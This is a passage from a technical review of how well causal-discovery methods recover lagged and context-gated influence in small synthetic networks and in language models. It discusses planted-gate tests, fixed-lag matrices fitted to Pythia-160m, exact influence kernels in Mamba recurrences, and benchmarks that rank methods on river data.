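The method did well on standard benchmarks, none of which contained planted gates. On four small synthetic structures, the best version for each had an average F1 between 0.80 and 0.86. The best scores were 0.73 on a simulated chaotic system and 0.67 on simulated brain scans. The improvement was clearest for lags. When Redden and colleagues used the method to interpret an existing transformer predictor, the share of correctly recovered links that had the correct lag rose by a median of 0.30 over 50 data sets, but the F1 barely changed.

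The graph shows what the predictor depends on, which may differ from the influences in the system. For example, suppose units y and z both copy m one step later, and only y has noise. The predictor is allowed to use other series' values from the current step, so it can predict y equally well from the current z or the previous m. If it uses z, clamping z changes its prediction of y, although changing z in the real network would not affect y. Redden and colleagues state that their graphs describe the predictor unless further assumptions hold.

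Gates add another problem, because the experiments clamp each series only at the first time step. Redden and colleagues argue that any other step would give equivalent results if the system's statistics are roughly constant. The two-source switch meets that condition, but its response depends on the context at the moment of clamping. Even with a perfect predictor, the method would give one of two incomplete answers:

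- If c is 1 at the first step, clamping a changes the prediction. Clamping b does nothing because its gate is closed, and clamping c at its maximum does nothing because it is already there.
- If c is 0, clamping b or c changes the prediction, but clamping a does not.

Repeating the procedure at many steps and grouping the results by context would recover both graphs. Some systems would still require clamping two series at once, and Redden and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss such joint effects. The method also keeps only one direction for each pair of series, so it would miss one of the two links when units influence each other. In a fully accessible artificial network, clamping the units themselves removes the need for a predictor.

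### Does a good fit mean correct influence?

A fitted model can predict accurately even if it captures little of the connectivity. Suppose each unit keeps 99% of its value at every step and receives fresh, independent input from the others. A model that leaves out every other unit still predicts the next step with an R² of 0.98, although the other units cause all of the changes. Running the model forward for many steps is a harder test because the missing influences accumulate, but even near-perfect results may not be enough to show that its connections are right.

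Zhang (2025), in *Enhancing the causal predictive power in recurrent network models of neural dynamics*, started with a known 200-unit network that performed a delayed decision task, and trained other 200-unit networks, called twins, to reproduce its behaviour and the activity of every unit. The twins did so almost perfectly, but their connections differed substantially from the original's. When Zhang applied the same perturbation to the original and a twin, the two networks' activity diverged drastically.

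The twins did share a small latent circuit with the original, and perturbations aligned with that circuit had highly consistent effects. This agrees with Valente and colleagues' results, where the effective weights were much easier to recover than the full set. A fitted model may therefore be reliable about how broad patterns influence one another but wrong about individual units. The abstract gives no error figures, and the task had no context-dependent gate, so how far this extends to gated networks is unknown.

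*Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* describes a similar test with spiking networks. Optogenetic perturbations use light to activate or silence chosen neurons. The researchers simulated two circuits, each with two areas of 250 neurons. In one, area A influenced area B but not the reverse, and in the other, both areas influenced each other. The two circuits' ordinary activity was almost identical. The researchers fitted two kinds of recurrent network to each circuit, then activated or silenced area B and measured how often area A still responded to a stimulus.

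The standard model fitted the ordinary activity better but predicted the effects of perturbations much worse. Its predictions of the change in response rate were off by an average of 48.5 percentage points, compared with 7 for a model with biological constraints. Most of the improvement came from two constraints: every neuron was either excitatory or inhibitory, and inhibitory neurons connected only within their own area. The circuits that produced the data followed both constraints, so the result shows that correct knowledge of the wiring helps. Imposing the same constraints on a model of an artificial network that does not follow them could make the fit worse.

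A model fitted to an artificial network can be tested on perturbed runs held out of the fit. The perturbations need to cover every context, because a correct model and one that lacks the gated link predict the same result while the gate is closed. If a gate is open at 5% of steps, there is a 36% chance that 20 perturbations at random times all fall while it is closed. Choosing times when the gate is likely to be open, or setting the context by hand, makes the test much more informative for the same number of runs.

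## Whether results on toy networks carry over to large models

Nobody has a complete answer key for a large language model, so tests on small networks give only indirect evidence of how a method will do there. They could support three claims:

- a method that fails on small networks will also fail on large models
- a method that succeeds on small networks will also succeed on large models
- the best method on small networks will also be the best on large models, even if its scores drop

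### When failure carries over

A failure that follows from the method's assumptions should carry over to large models. For example, no single set of fixed weights can describe the two-source switch, even if the switch is a tiny part of a model with a million other units. More data would not correct the fit, because it would only make the estimate of the average across contexts more precise.

Other failures come from the toy network itself. A balanced exclusive-or hides its links completely, but ordinary text is unlikely to balance two contexts so exactly. A short recording can also make a flexible method look worse than other methods, even if it would do better on millions of tokens. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, trained transformers to predict simulated time series, then inferred the links from the trained models. Established methods such as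 PCMCI needed less data on simple linear systems, but the transformers kept improving as the recordings grew and generally did better on nonlinear systems.

An experimenter can check for both problems by lengthening the recording and making the contexts unequal. If the method still fails and one of its assumptions explains why, it will probably also fail on a large model with the same kind of gate.

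One failure has appeared in both small and large models, although it concerns a scoring rule rather than a causal-discovery method. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how researchers choose between circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and connections. The usual score, faithfulness, measures how closely the output still matches the full model's when the signals outside the circuit are replaced. Geng and colleagues compared circuits of equal size and counted how often the higher-scoring one reproduced the model's behaviour less well on new prompts.

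When the replacement signals came from other prompts, this happened for 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs across ten InterpBench models, whose mechanisms are known, and for 4.4% to 7.8% in four tasks on pretrained language models. Replacing the signals with zeros raised the ranges to 8.4–70.2% and 18.6–53.4%, respectively. The problem found in the small models also occurred in the larger ones.

### What changes in a language model

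Most language models are transformers, which carry information from one token to the next differently than recurrent networks do. Each layer reads the previous layer's activity at the current token and earlier ones. Changing layer 5 at token 10 can affect layer 6 at token 11 but cannot affect layer 5 at token 11. If the text is fixed, the true lagged influence between two units in the same layer is therefore always zero. An answer key for a transformer has to list links between layers as well as between tokens.

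The lag also depends on content, because attention can select an earlier token based on what it contains. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses a copying task in which a model reads A B C D, then some other tokens, then A B C, and should predict D. Adding tokens between the two sequences lengthens the lag without changing the rule.

Training also spreads signals over many units. Pythia-160m, a small language model, has 768 units in each layer. If a link of strength 1 connects two random patterns that each span all 768 units, a typical unit-to-unit coefficient is about 0.0013. Detecting one such coefficient at the 5% level with 80% probability takes about 1.2 million tokens, assuming the switch's noise level and independent source units of variance 1. Many researchers therefore work with features instead of units. They get these features from a sparse autoencoder,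 a network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of many patterns, only a few of which are active at once.

Contexts in language are numerous, overlapping and unlabelled. A sentence can be legal, quoted and in the past tense at once, and any of these properties might open a gate. One approach is to find the circuit for each prompt first and look for contexts afterwards. Makou and colleagues' method, ACC++, finds these circuits from a single run per prompt by tracing information through the attention layers, without intervening on the model. On a task of predicting which person receives something, the circuits for individual prompts fell into recurring families. These families might correspond to contexts, but they do not show which part of the model selects between them.

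A transformer's activity is also normally noise-free for a given text, so it varies only when the text does. This can produce the same ties as the noise-free relay. In the phrase "as a matter of fact", each word nearly determines the next, so an influence on "fact" from "matter" at lag 2 looks like an influence from "as" at lag 4. Adding noise to the activity would separate the two influences, but it could also change how the model processes the phrase.

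Finally, the statistics of the activity change as the model reads. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) measured this in two pretrained language models. The correlation between activity at different tokens depended on their position in the text as well as the distance between them. The number of dimensions needed to describe the activity grew steadily with position. Activity at the previous 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance at the current one. Some of that would be expected by chance, because in a layer with 2,000 units any 500 unrelated directions would capture about a quarter of a random pattern's variance.

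These changes can occur without any gate, and they violate the constant statistics that most causal-discovery methods assume. The overlap with earlier activity also makes individual influences harder to isolate. If the other variables in a regression explain 80% of a source's variance, estimating its weight takes five times as much data as it would if the source were uncorrelated with them, for the same precision. However, an analyst can run a language model on any number of documents. Splitting 50 million tokens into documents of 1,000 gives 50,000 examples of each position, enough to analyse positions separately.

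### A transformer that chooses its lag

A small transformer can serve as a planted test case for lags that depend on the input. In *Selective Induction Heads*, D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025) generate sequences in which each token depends on the token k steps earlier. They use the same transition rule throughout, but choose k at random for each sequence and do not give the model its value. To predict the next token well, the model has to infer k from the sequence.

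They show how to set the weights of a three-layer transformer to do this:

1. The first layer computes how probable each token would be under every permitted lag.
2. The second layer averages these probabilities over the sequence, after scaling them to add up to 1 at each token.
3. The third layer gives most weight to the lag with the highest average and copies the token at that distance.

This hand-built network performed as well as transformers trained from scratch, and its attention patterns resembled theirs. Transformers with only two attention layers could not do the task.

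A simple example shows what weights a fixed-lag method would produce on such data. Suppose tokens are 1 or −1, and each repeats the token k steps back with probability 0.9, where the lag k is 1 in half the sequences and 2 in the other half. Within a sequence, the correct weight is 0.8 at the true lag and zero at the other. A linear regression over all the sequences gives weights of 0.13 at lag 1 and 0.67 at lag 2. Lag 2 gets most of the weight because tokens two steps apart are also correlated when the true lag is 1, so lag 2 predicts fairly well in both kinds of sequence. Someone reading the pooled weights would conclude that lag 1 hardly matters, although it is the true lag in half the sequences.

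Analysing each sequence separately solves the problem here because the lag is constant within each one. In ordinary text the lag can change at every token, so this test is easier than the real problem.

The gate in this transformer is also soft. The third layer weights each lag in proportion to exp(β × average), where the constant β controls how strongly the weights favor the lag with the higher average. In the example above, the long-run averages for lags 1 and 2 are 0.532 and 0.468 if the true lag is 1, and 0.34 and 0.66 if it is 2. With β = 20, the wrong lag gets 22% of the weight in the first case and 0.2% in the second, no matter how long the sequence is. The answer key therefore needs a minimum link size, as it does for tanh gates.

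Every earlier token also has a small influence on the output because it contributes to the evidence about the lag. Intervening on a token 100 steps back can change the prediction even though the model never copies from that position. The key should record this as an influence on the choice of lag, separate from the influence of the copied token.

### Fixed lag matrices for Pythia-160m

Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, looked for lagged influence in a real language model. They describe one layer's activity as a linear combination of features z, which follow

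z(t) = B₁ z(t−1) + B₂ z(t−2) + … + B₂₀ z(t−20) + M z(t) + noise

Each matrix B holds the influences at one lag, and M holds influences within the same token. The features and matrices are trained together, with penalties that push most matrix entries toward zero. Song and colleagues fitted this model to Pythia-160m's activity on 50 million tokens of text. They then merged the 20 lag matrices by keeping only the largest value for each pair of features (max-pooling).

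In a small synthetic example with one lag, the method accurately recovered both kinds of links. In larger synthetic tests, with 128 to 1,024 dimensions and 50 million samples, the recovered features had an average correlation of about 0.9 with the true ones. That score measures whether the method found the right features, but not whether it found the right links. The data also came from the linear model that the method assumes, so these tests don't show how the method handles gates.

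To test on real activity, Song and colleagues chose text with predictable patterns, such as legal documents in which "appeals" tends to precede "affirmed". For each pattern, they picked a pair of features that responded to it and divided the pair's coefficient by the standard deviation of all entries in the matrix. The scores were 19.95 for legal text, 8.63 for XML and 2.66 for email. A regression on features from an ordinary sparse autoencoder scored 0.54, 0.94 and 0.74, respectively.

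These scores measure how much a link stands out from the rest of the matrix, not how accurate its coefficient is. A penalty that sets most coefficients to zero by itself raises the score. For example, setting a random 99% of the other entries to zero would cut the standard deviation to about a tenth and so multiply the score by about ten, without making the chosen coefficient more accurate.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that language models are nonlinear, but they defend the linear model because many successful interpretability methods use linear approximations, which are also easier to understand. Earlier work suggests that such approximations capture much of the variance "within specific contexts". They also argue that nonlinear alternatives are far too slow because these methods repeatedly compute a Jacobian, which takes about ten seconds each time with several thousand dimensions.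 One nonlinear method ran out of memory above 200 dimensions.

The computational argument is strong, but the argument about variance supports a separate linear model for each context rather than one for all text. The two-source switch is exactly linear within each context, so the poor fit comes from pooling the contexts.

With 3,072 features and 20 lags, the lag matrices contain about 189 million coefficients. The main problem is probably that none of these coefficients can change with context, so the model would dilute or miss gated links, just as a pooled linear fit does. The penalties would then shrink the diluted weights further. The amount of data is probably a smaller problem, since there are about 800 tokens for each of the 61,440 coefficients that predict a given feature.

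Max-pooling also understates influence when the lag varies. Suppose one feature always copies another at full strength, but at a lag that is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 20 tokens. If the source takes a new independent value at each token, the coefficient for this pair is 0.05 in each of the 20 lag matrices. Max-pooling therefore gives 0.05, while adding the coefficients would give the correct total of 1. If the pooling takes the largest signed value, a feature that only suppresses another will appear to have no influence.

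A shared topic can make two features appear linked when neither influences the other. Suppose each feature equals the document's topic plus independent noise, and topic and noise each have a variance of 1. A regression that predicts one feature from 20 past values of both gives every past value the same weight, about 0.024. Song and colleagues report that a link from nationality words to the nouns that follow them had consistent coefficients across the whole 20-token window. They take this as a sign that the relation operates over a broad range of lags, but a shared topic would produce the same pattern. They also found that strongly linked features tend to be active in very similar prompts, which could result from either influence or a shared topic.

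Their examples also hint at context dependence. One link runs from feature 1657, described as formal words such as "senate", to feature 1124, described as adjectives in formal writing. A longer list from the same trained model includes a link from 1124 to 1657, but there 1124 represents a text-encoding label and 1657 represents tags at the start of a web document. The two features apparently carry different signals in different kinds of text, but the model uses a single coefficient in each direction for all of them.

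The features all come from one layer. On fixed text, changing a feature at one token cannot affect that layer at a later token, so none of the lagged links describes a direct effect inside the model. The links may still usefully describe how features follow one another in text. An analyst could look for influence within the model by using the same kind of regression to predict one layer's features from those of the layer below.

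Such a regression could include products of features to allow for gates, but the 61,440 past values form about 1.9 billion pairs for each target. Sparse features also make gates harder to detect, because two independent features that are each active at 1% of tokens are both active at only one token in 10,000. The full 50 million tokens would contain about 5,000 such cases, which is probably enough to detect a strong gate. A recording of 10,000 tokens, which is ample for the hand-built switch, would contain about one.

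### Gradients instead of attention scores

Wang and colleagues used their simulated time series, where they knew the true links, to test whether lagged influence can be inferred from attention scores, the weights a transformer gives each earlier position. The scores recovered the links fairly well in one-layer transformers but were little help in deeper ones, because each position already contains a mixture of information from other positions by the time later layers read it.

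Gradients worked much better. A gradient measures how much the prediction changes when one input changes slightly, counting effects through every path in the network. Wang and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, a link exists exactly when the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the target's next value is above zero. If the noise is Gaussian with constant variance, they can use the gradient of the prediction instead. In practice, they approximate it with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a prediction back to the inputs, and then keep the k strongest sources for each target.

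Squaring prevents the opposite influences of a sign-flipping gate from cancelling, just as taking absolute values does when averaging Jacobians. The result is still only a union graph unless the analyst keeps the values for each time step.

Wang and colleagues also suggest judging which links are reliable by ranking the possible sources at every time step. They find that true links have higher average ranks that vary less from step to step. This works sensibly for permanent links, but a gated link should rank high when it is open and low when it is closed, so keeping only links with stable ranks would tend to discard the gated ones.

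In tests where the links differed between periods, accuracy improved with more data, but having more periods greatly increased the amount needed. Telling the model which period it was in reduced that amount. Hidden common causes lowered accuracy, but running a second causal-discovery method designed for them recovered much of the lost accuracy.

These transformers were trained on simulated series, so the results show that gradients can recover the process that generated the data. Whether gradients also reveal what happens inside the network is a separate question, and large language models differ from these transformers in size and training. The comparison is still a good reason to distrust attention scores in deep models, since they failed even where the right answer was known.

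### Known influence inside a gated recurrence

Some language models contain recurrent parts whose influences can be calculated exactly. Mamba, the network Gu and Dao introduced, gives each channel of a layer a set of memory cells that update separately:

hₙ(t) = Aₙ(t) hₙ(t−1) + Bₙ(t) x(t)

y(t) = Σₙ Cₙ(t) hₙ(t)

Here x is the channel's input, hₙ is the value in memory cell n, and y is the output. Aₙ sets how much of the old value the cell keeps, Bₙ how much of the input it stores, and Cₙ how much of the cell reaches the output. All three depend on the current input to the layer, so they act as gates. The actual network also adds a direct connection from x(t) to y(t), which matters only at lag 0.

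Substituting the first equation into itself gives

hₙ(t) = Bₙ(t) x(t) + Aₙ(t) Bₙ(t−1) x(t−1) + Aₙ(t) Aₙ(t−1) Bₙ(t−2) x(t−2) + …

The influence of the input at step s on the output at a later step t is therefore

K(t, s) = Σₙ Cₙ(t) [Aₙ(t) Aₙ(t−1) … Aₙ(s+1)] Bₙ(s)

If the gates keep their recorded values, changing x(s) by any amount changes y(t) by exactly K(t, s) times that amount. A single run provides all the numbers needed to compute K(t, s).

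In Mamba, Aₙ(t) = exp(−λₙ Δ(t)), where λₙ is fixed and Δ(t) depends on the input. The product of the A terms is exp(−λₙ [Δ(s+1) + … + Δ(t)]), so how much a value fades depends on the total of Δ since it arrived, not on the number of steps. Suppose a cell keeps 99% of its value at an ordinary word but only 10% at the end of a sentence. After 30 steps, it retains 74% of a stored value if no sentence has ended, 7% if one has and 0.8% if two have. The influence at lag 30 therefore differs by a factor of about 100 between the first case and the last.

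K leaves out the input's effect on the gates. A single cell with Aₙ = 1 − g and Bₙ = g is the latch described earlier, except that its gate can open partway. If g depends on x, a small change in x(s) changes h(s) at the rate

g(s) + g′(s) [x(s) − h(s−1)]

where g′ is the slope of the gate. The first term is the influence through the stored value, and the second is the influence through the gate. If g is a logistic function of x, x(s) is 0 and the cell previously held 2, the first term is 0.5 and the second is −0.5. The total effect of a small change is then zero, although the path through the stored value is half open. An answer key should list the two parts separately.

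This separation is especially useful in Mamba because each memory cell stores input from only one channel, so within the recurrence one channel can influence another only through the gates. The layer has two known kinds of influence: direct influence within a channel, given by K, and gating influence between channels, given by derivatives like the one above.

An experimenter could run a causal-discovery method on recordings of x and y from a trained language model and score the method's results against these values. For a text of 1,000 tokens, K gives 500,500 influences per channel, each at a known lag and in its actual context. This would test the method on real text, with learned gates and unlabelled contexts.

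The key, K, covers only the recurrence in one layer. Mamba also mixes each position with the three before it ahead of the recurrence, and multiplies the output by another gate afterwards. Influence across several layers passes through many such steps. A method could therefore recover K accurately and still fail on the whole model, but failing to recover K would count heavily against the method, since the recurrence is one of the simplest parts of the network.

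### Small networks as controls

Small networks can also help researchers interpret results from large models. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, to test whether language models use different computations to copy common and rare words. The circuits for common and rare words contained different connections, which might suggest a gate controlled by word frequency.

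Further tests found no reliable sign that the models use separate mechanisms for words of different frequencies. Connections found only in circuits for one frequency range also helped with the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most frequency ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the extraction on words of the same frequency also produced different circuits. The differences seem to come largely from the search, which has to choose among connections that can substitute for one another.

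This result is meaningful only if the tests can detect a real gate, so Makou and colleagues trained small transformers that contained one. The network had to copy a token from the prompt under one cue, and ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer under another. In six of these networks, disabling components confirmed that the two rules used different parts. The same circuit-discovery procedure then found differences between the rules in both the connections and what they did.

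The control makes the negative result in the Pythia models more convincing, but it does not rule out every kind of gate. The main test could reliably detect only differences in accuracy of at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. It also compared connections between whole components, so it could have missed a gate that acts on one feature or token position. A better control would be a planted gate as weak and local as the one researchers suspect.

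Finding different lagged graphs in two contexts is weak evidence of a gate if repeated analyses of a single context produce graphs that differ just as much. An analyst should check how well each context's graph predicts the effects of interventions in the other context.

### Does the ranking of methods hold?

*CausalRivers* (Stein, Shadaydeh and colleagues, 2025) is the best available test of whether rankings carry over to real data. It contains five years of water-flow measurements from more than 1,000 stations in Germany. The true graph is known because water flows downstream. The lags vary, as in a gated network, because rivers flow faster when they carry more water.

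A simple linear version of Granger causality was among the best methods. On groups of five connected stations, its average AUROC was 0.80, where 1 means that every true link ranks above every false one and 0.5 is chance. PCMCI scored 0.65 and DYNOTEARS 0.61, while a baseline that assumed smaller rivers flow into larger ones scored 0.75. These scores are somewhat inflated because Stein and colleagues used the best settings for each method, which an analyst without the true graph could not identify.

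DYNOTEARS shows that a method can do well on synthetic data and poorly on real data. It had an F1 of 0.99 on Ferdous and Gani's raw simulated data, but scored at or near chance on several sets of river stations. A neural network that had learned to infer graphs from synthetic series also did poorly on the rivers, scoring 0.60 or 0.65 on groups of five stations, depending on its design. Further training on Bavarian rivers with known graphs improved one version's results on every set of stations in eastern Germany, and that version then beat the best other method on half of them. Training a method in a similar way for use on language models would require real examples with known answers, which the gated recurrence might partly supply.

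Stein and colleagues did not rank the methods on synthetic data, so the closest comparison is with the simulated systems of Herdeanu and colleagues. Both benchmarks include DYNOTEARS, a version of PCMCI, and VARLiNGAM, a linear method that uses non-Gaussian noise to determine the direction of links. The table shows the AUROC scores of these three methods. The dry-month and flood columns use fewer stations than the five-year column.

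| Method | Simulated coupled systems | Same, with noise | Simulated atmosphere and ocean | Rivers, five years | Rivers, dry month | Rivers, flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCMCI or PCMCI+ | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| DYNOTEARS | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| VARLiNGAM | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

The methods rank in the same order in all three simulated columns, with PCMCI+ first and VARLiNGAM last. On five years of river data, VARLiNGAM ranks first. The order also changes between the dry month and the flood, although the rivers and their connections are the same. Biswas and Shlizerman found a similar reversal between PC and PCMCI when they moved from rivers to chaotic maps.

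Results can differ even between simulated systems. Adding a time lag to Herdeanu and colleagues' coupled systems lowered every method's score to between 0.50 and 0.55, leaving little difference by which to rank them. In a second climate model, based on El Niño, every method scored between 0.49 and 0.51. Both climate models are simulations, so this benchmark cannot show whether a ranking holds on real observations.

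The evidence on neural methods also conflicts. Herdeanu and colleagues found that simpler methods generally beat deep learning methods, and Stein and colleagues found no advantage for nonlinear methods on river data. Wang and colleagues found that their transformers beat simpler methods on data they had simulated themselves, especially with long recordings. The studies used different neural methods and different data, so it is unclear which difference matters more.

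These comparisons show that the ranking of methods can change with the noise, the lags and even the month of recording. None of them includes planted gates or a language model, so they cannot show which method would rank first in either case. An experimenter choosing a method for a language model should therefore compare the candidates on toy networks with variable lags, overlapping contexts and sparse features, then repeat the comparison on a gated recurrence from a trained model.
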